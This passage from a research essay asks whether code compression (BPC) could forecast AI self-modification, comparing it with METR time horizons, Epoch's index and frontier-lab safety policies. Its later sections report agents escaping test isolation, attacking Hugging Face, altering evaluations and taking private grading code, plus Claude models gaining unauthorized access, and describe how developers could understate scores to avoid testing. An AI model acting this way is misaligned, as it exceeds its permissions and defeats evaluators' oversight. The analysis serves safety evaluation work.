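Adding a measure can make a forecast worse, as the Elo rating did when the forecast started from compute. The forecast errors are also uncertain, because few models were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months. None of the six benchmarks in the backtest tested programming.

Pimpale and colleagues separately tested how well each measure predicts a benchmark score when that measure's value for the new model is already known. The error was 6.8 points for the combined benchmark score, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. BPC belongs in this comparison because nobody can measure it until the model is at least partly trained. To improve on these forecasts, BPC would need an error below 6.8 points, or would have to reduce that error when added to the combined score.

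In February 2025 the team used release date and Elo to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They predicted 54% for an agent with a simple scaffold and 87% for one with the best scaffold available. In late 2025, Xia and colleagues measured 74.2% for Gemini 3 Pro with only a command line, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast was about 20 points too low for simple scaffolds and about 6 points too high for the best ones.

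The larger error probably reflects training for agent work. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best scaffolds to add 33 points. Letting Gemini 3 Pro write its own tools added only 3, because newer models already worked well with simple tools. The team had warned that its forecasts might be too cautious because of models trained to reason. The scaffolds also differed, which may account for some of the 20 points.

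Another forecast of the same benchmark was too optimistic. In a LessWrong forum discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Aaron Staley pointed out that the widely read scenario *AI 2027* required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score at the time was 75%.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for AI research is more relevant to self-modification but much less precise. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built software on all six AI-building tasks in Singularity-Bench. That suggests the central estimate was reasonable, though the two benchmarks test different work. The interval, at almost eight years, is too wide to help a developer much in deciding when to add safeguards.

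### METR's time horizon

Scores on a fixed benchmark can't rise above 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, introduced a scale based on human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

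chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures give b = 0.82 and a predicted success rate of about 26% on an eight-hour task. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

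In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on this measure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, at the top of Cotra's range.

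Extrapolating the trend in time horizons by date would have come fairly close. ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days during 2025 and about 210 days over the longer run in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. From there, doubling every 135 days gives about 27 hours by late October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already out, and doubling every 210 days gives about 15 hours. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks, but the faster trend was off by only a factor of 1.5 without using any information about the new models. A forecast from BPC would have to be more accurate than that to be an improvement.

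The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, lowering them by up to 20%.

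Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

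The measure also had too few long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated the measure with longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

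### Success on tests and success at work

METR's update also included tasks that require judgment, the weaker part of the second link from programming to modifying AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline above METR's bar for designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

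*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with records of research work inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, the internal horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolations for the same models were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

This is strong evidence that tidy tests overstate how much ordinary research an agent can do alone, but weaker evidence about danger, because an agent that fails at most research tasks could still succeed at one harmful modification, especially if it can make many attempts and check the results automatically. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks employees assign may be impossible for anyone. Forecasters have to decide whether to predict test scores or what agents do at work, since the two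 can differ more than thirtyfold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Single benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years. Epoch AI links old and new ones through models tested on both, and uses these links to estimate how difficult each benchmark is. A model gets a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which converts an index value back into an expected score on that benchmark.

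Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports general index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate software engineering index, the top two swap places, with 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for Astra. A forecast of programming ability based on the general index would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order. The scores also change over time. By October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place.

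Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A forecast of the index based on pre-training could have failed. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of those first models, scored about 137. Adding 6 points a year gives about 149 by October 2026, but the leading models scored above 166. A forecast based on BPC would probably have missed much of that acceleration too.

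### Where compression has an advantage

| | Code BPC | METR's time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest measurement | During pre-training | Once the model can work as an agent | Once the model has taken several benchmarks |
| Closed models | Only the developer can measure it | Outsiders can measure it with access to the model | Outsiders can measure it with access to the model |
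| Saturation | No ceiling in sight, but values change with the test files | Needs ever longer tasks | Needs new, harder benchmarks |
| Closeness to self-modification | Predicting the text of code | Completing software and machine-learning tasks | General ability, with a separate software index |

BPC's clearest advantage is that it is available early, mainly to developers, who can measure it during pre-training. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't cover every release. Its public page had no logged updates between May 8 and early October 2026.

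Outsiders lose most of that advantage because they need a model's weights to measure its BPC. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. By the time an outsider measures a given BPC in an open model, a closed model has probably had the corresponding abilities for months.

METR's horizon and the ECI are better evidence than BPC for judging a model that is ready for use. Both test finished models, so their results include the effects of post-training, and METR's tasks include some of the work of building AI systems. However, neither measures whether an agent changes itself without permission. BPC could still help developers decide, during pre-training, how soon to prepare the METR and ECI tests.

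### A direct test of compression

To find out whether BPC improves forecasts of coding ability, researchers would make two forecasts for every new model. One would use its release date, training compute and existing coding scores, and the other would use the same information plus BPC. They would publish both before testing the model, then compare the errors over several generations of models. To test BPC as an early signal, they would also have to compare forecasts made during pre-training, when the model's own coding scores are not yet available.

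The models should come from many developers, and the researchers should give each base model the same post-training and scaffold. Otherwise, a developer's better agent training could look like a failure of BPC. The test files should be new to every model, have a fixed mix of languages, and include training scripts and agent scaffolds. Each new batch also needs the same reference models.

Researchers should check forecasts against the share of realistic changes to AI software that an agent completes, such as repairing a scaffold or speeding up a training script. Tests the agent can't see should determine whether it completed each change. Researchers should separately record any changes it makes without permission.

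A useful study would need more models than most published comparisons have. In the earlier example, BPC had a partial correlation of 0.47 with the score. Researchers would need about 36 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the 5% significance level, with three other predictors in the forecast. If each developer contributed four models whose deviations were correlated at 0.5, researchers would need about 90 models. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with the same grouping would take about 220.

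Tan and colleagues' 80 open base models nearly meet the smaller requirement, but someone would still have to turn each one into an agent and test it. OpenAI already has loss measurements on its own code for 13 base models. Even if those models were independent, a sample of 13 would reliably reveal only a partial correlation of about 0.79 or higher.

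## What developers track and what deployed systems have done

Nobody has run that direct test, but Anthropic has written a similar measure into its safety rules. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required full safety testing once a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. Effective compute is the amount of training compute a baseline model would need to match a model's performance. Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets, in areas such as coding and science. The policy doesn't specify what to measure on those datasets, but loss is the obvious choice for a model still in pre-training.

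### A fourfold rise in effective compute

To estimate effective compute, a developer trains baseline models with increasing amounts of compute, plots their performance against compute, and finds the amount of compute at which the curve matches the new model's performance. If the new model uses twice as much compute as the last one, and a better algorithm makes that compute twice as productive, its effective compute is four times as high.

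A fourfold rise in compute can lower loss on code only slightly. Luo and colleagues' scaling law predicts a loss of 0.2657 for a model with 6.37 billion parameters and 127 billion training tokens. Doubling both numbers quadruples the compute but lowers the predicted loss by only 3.6%, to 0.2561. The model they trained at the original size had a loss of 0.2568, which the law predicts for a model with about 3.6 times as much compute. An error in the curve could therefore nearly set off the trigger without any real improvement. A developer can reduce the error by making the curve pass through the last model it tested, but the margin is still narrow.

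The policy's second trigger was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure their effect, so six months that produced a breakthrough in reasoning training would have counted the same as six months of minor adjustments.

The six-month limit would probably have triggered most of the tests before effective compute had risen fourfold. A later version of the policy gives an example of ordinary progress in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold rise would take less than four months. The effective compute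 trigger would therefore have mattered most when progress accelerated, which is also when an early warning is most valuable.

Effective compute could also have stopped a training run. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would not train another with equal or greater capabilities. It would compare the two models during pre-training and pause if the new model's effective compute matched the old one's.

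Anthropic called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace it. The first version of the policy, from 2023, called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't make confident predictions for such a buffer with its techniques, and that it had relied on observations and rough estimates. *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether either trigger had been met. A commenter replied that the policy already called for a full assessment at least every six months.

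### From a trigger to a judgement

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), the fourfold trigger appears only in the changelog. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and originally promised an extra analysis whenever it released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. The policy gives no numerical threshold for that judgement. GovAI, a research organization, considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they rely largely on the company's own account.

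Effective compute was previously used to decide when to test a model. In April, version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* brought it back to describe what dangerous acceleration would look like. The policy uses "effective scaleup" to explain what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean, and is the source of the example with 9-fold and 81-fold increases.

### Thresholds for automated research

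In version 2.2, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By February 2026, Anthropic found this ability increasingly difficult to rule out and described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like." It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on sabotage risk anyway.

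The latest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), took effect in July and gives two ways to cross the current threshold. Either Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. The doubling is relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

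The second comparison matters if progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI assistance, but AI keeps it growing at the old rate of ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since ninefold growth would otherwise take two years, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it is meant to capture the start of rapid recursive self-improvement. The company admits that it has had difficulty turning this into a workable test.

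OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the first if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The second requires fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognize either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it once did, sustained for several months. OpenAI's tests have included reproducing published research and completing coding tasks taken from its employees' work.

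The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate levels for accelerating and automating AI development. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could replace any Google team working on AI at a comparable cost. The company has checked how close its models are to these levels using RE-Bench, the machine-learning engineering tasks on which Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast performance.

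These thresholds describe the outcome that worries the companies, not a loss or a compression score. That makes them more relevant than BPC, but some of them can be confirmed only after progress has accelerated. BPC could give earlier warning if someone established which values tend to come before such an acceleration.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws rely on training compute, which is known even earlier than BPC. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 later adopted the same figure.

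Heim and Koessler (2024) explain the reasoning behind such laws in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute generally goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. Because these correlations are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They recommend using it only to decide which models need closer examination, and using direct tests to decide which safeguards to require.

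BPC removes the first of these steps because it measures loss instead of inferring it from compute, so it should indicate capability more accurately. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with half the compute, the new model has the same BPC but looks weaker when judged by compute.

Both measures miss most of the effect of post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, could thus come to perform like one trained with 10^26. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to a model's compute, so counting it would hardly have changed the total. (That figure predates the heavy spending on reasoning training.)

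Compute has practical advantages that are hard to match. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler point out that compute is also harder to manipulate, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer might be able to worsen a model's benchmark score or BPC without making the model much less capable.

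Heim and Koessler think effective compute is a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Anthropic's experience supports this view. A regulator could still use raw compute to decide which developers must report a loss, then use the reported losses to decide which models to test first.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

AI companies' records show what models do when they can access the code that builds their successors, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites a securities filing. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

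A share of code is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Other measures of the speedup give much smaller figures than the volume of code does. The table includes Anthropic's view in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and an outside estimate reported by AP (2026).

| What was compared | Reported change | Basis |
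|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times as much | Lines of code |
| Researchers' output with Claude Mythos Preview against output without AI, March 2026 | About 4 times as much | Median estimate in a poll of 130 employees |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI research with AI against without it, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast | The company's judgement |
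| Speed of Anthropic's AI development, autumn 2026 against a year earlier | About twice as fast | Outside assessment |

Anthropic believes the first two figures overstate the real gain. More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, and even doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress, because experiments still need compute and time. A forecast of self-modification could therefore look right or wrong depending on which of these figures it predicted.

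The company also estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic presents this as one of three measures that could inform the public, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the work, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

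By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely without people. Because Claude rated its own work, a shared tendency to overestimate its contribution could affect both the investigation and the rating. The rise is large enough that some real change is likely, but the exact percentage is less certain.

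The figures support the second link, from writing good programs to modifying AI systems, more directly than most benchmarks do. There is also some evidence that judgement, which had been the weaker part of that link, has improved. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

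In another test, models proposed the next step at 129 points where a human researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal to the researcher's actual choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked points where its researchers had chosen badly, the result shows improvement between models but doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

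None of this shows whether BPC would have predicted the change. Anthropic doesn't publish the BPC of its base models, and agents may have taken on more work partly because of post-training, better tools or managers who were more willing to delegate.

### Agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a board they had no permission to use, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test calculated its scores.

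OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), also describes how five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on July 19, using what others had already done. The five agents altered evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

This isn't clearly self-modification, since neither account describes a lasting change to the agents' scaffolds, their weights or the code that trains their successors. But it came close to the systems that matter for the forecast, because companies use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready and sometimes which version to keep. An agent that alters those evaluations can affect its successors without changing any training code.

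The attack required considerable technical ability, so a measure of programming skill might have indicated that such an attack was becoming feasible. But BPC could not have shown that the isolation would fail or that the agents would look for the scoring method. The same models could not have attacked Hugging Face from a properly sealed environment.

Incidents at Anthropic show even more clearly how much the harm a model can do depends on its access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is usual in such tests. A model following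 its instructions could therefore do harm without intending to escape, so the motive is quite different from the one METR found at OpenAI.

Oversight can also miss an incident for months. One of the four cases took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out the relevant ones. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

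Ordinary monitoring at Anthropic also depends heavily on AI. According to IT之家, an automated system blocked roughly 20,000 agent actions in August, about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. Most of the flagged transcripts are probably harmless, but the fourth link, from self-modification to harm, depends on whether the automated checks pass the dangerous ones to human reviewers.

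METR had examined this kind of risk earlier in the year in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an automated summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the main finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very robust. BPC is relevant only to the means. Motive depends on training and instructions, and opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring.

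### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk

The strongest argument for tracking ability comes from an outside review of how safe these arrangements are. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

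If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, even an imprecise measure that warns of greater ability is valuable. The abilities that matter here are covert ones, which the first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its models are unlikely to have in strong form. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Base-model perplexity may be useful because OpenAI's researchers found that it tracks the ability to reason without writing out steps. A sharp fall in perplexity would be a good reason to check the report's first claim again, though it wouldn't show that a model was hiding anything.

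Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which is the source of AP's figure on the speed of development. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. The doubling that AP reports is relative to a year earlier, when AI was already helping with the work, so it would not settle by itself whether the threshold had been crossed.

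METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Measuring automation directly takes a lot of judgement, even with extensive access.

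### How a developer could shift the score

The simplest way for a developer to avoid tests triggered by a low BPC is to report worse predictions than the model can make. For example, mixing every prediction with 10% random guessing before calculating the score adds at most 0.15 bits per token, or 0.043 BPC at 3.5 characters per token. On the line fitted to Huang and colleagues' models, an increase of 0.043 BPC makes a model look about 10 points worse at programming, although its weights haven't changed.

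The choice of tokenization is a less obvious way to understate how well a model compresses a file. Most tokenizers can represent the same file in several ways, but a model learns mainly from one of them, so it will usually predict the text worse if the tester feeds it one character at a time. An evaluator can counter this by trying several ways of splitting the text and several context lengths, then recording the smallest compressed size. The smallest size is the right one to use because any working compression proves that the model can predict at least that well.

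Changes to the training data are harder to detect. A developer could save most of its ordinary GitHub code for a late stage of training and measure the base model before that stage. It could also teach programming mainly with artificial exercises, which might produce a model that programs well but is poor at predicting the code in people's repositories. Either choice might have honest reasons, so evaluators couldn't assume that a developer whose model scored high was trying to avoid testing. They could measure the model at several points, including just before reinforcement learning begins.

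The choice of test files matters too, especially if the score combines several subjects, as Anthropic's plan did. Suppose a new model's effective compute has risen sixfold on code but only 1.5-fold on science. If the two subjects count equally in a geometric average, the overall rise is threefold, which is too small to require full testing. If code counts for 80%, the rise is about 4.5-fold and the model needs full testing. A regulator interested in self-modification should therefore fix the weights in advance or apply the trigger to code separately.

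Secret, newly written test files would stop developers from training on the test or choosing favorable files, but not from deliberately reporting worse predictions. To prevent that, an outside evaluator has to run the model, or at least control the software that calculates the score. The evaluator should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that the developer can't submit a weaker model and build its agent from a stronger one.

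Such access is becoming more realistic. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access similar to its own risk teams' and have them monitor key measurements. Companies may still want to keep BPC confidential, since competitors could use it to judge how well a new training method works. An evaluator could protect that information by publishing only whether the new model beat a reference model by more than an agreed margin.

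The evaluator should keep the test files off the developer's systems except during the measurement, and replace them after each use. At OpenAI, agents obtained private grading code from the company's computers, so files stored there might not stay secret even if every employee followed the rules.
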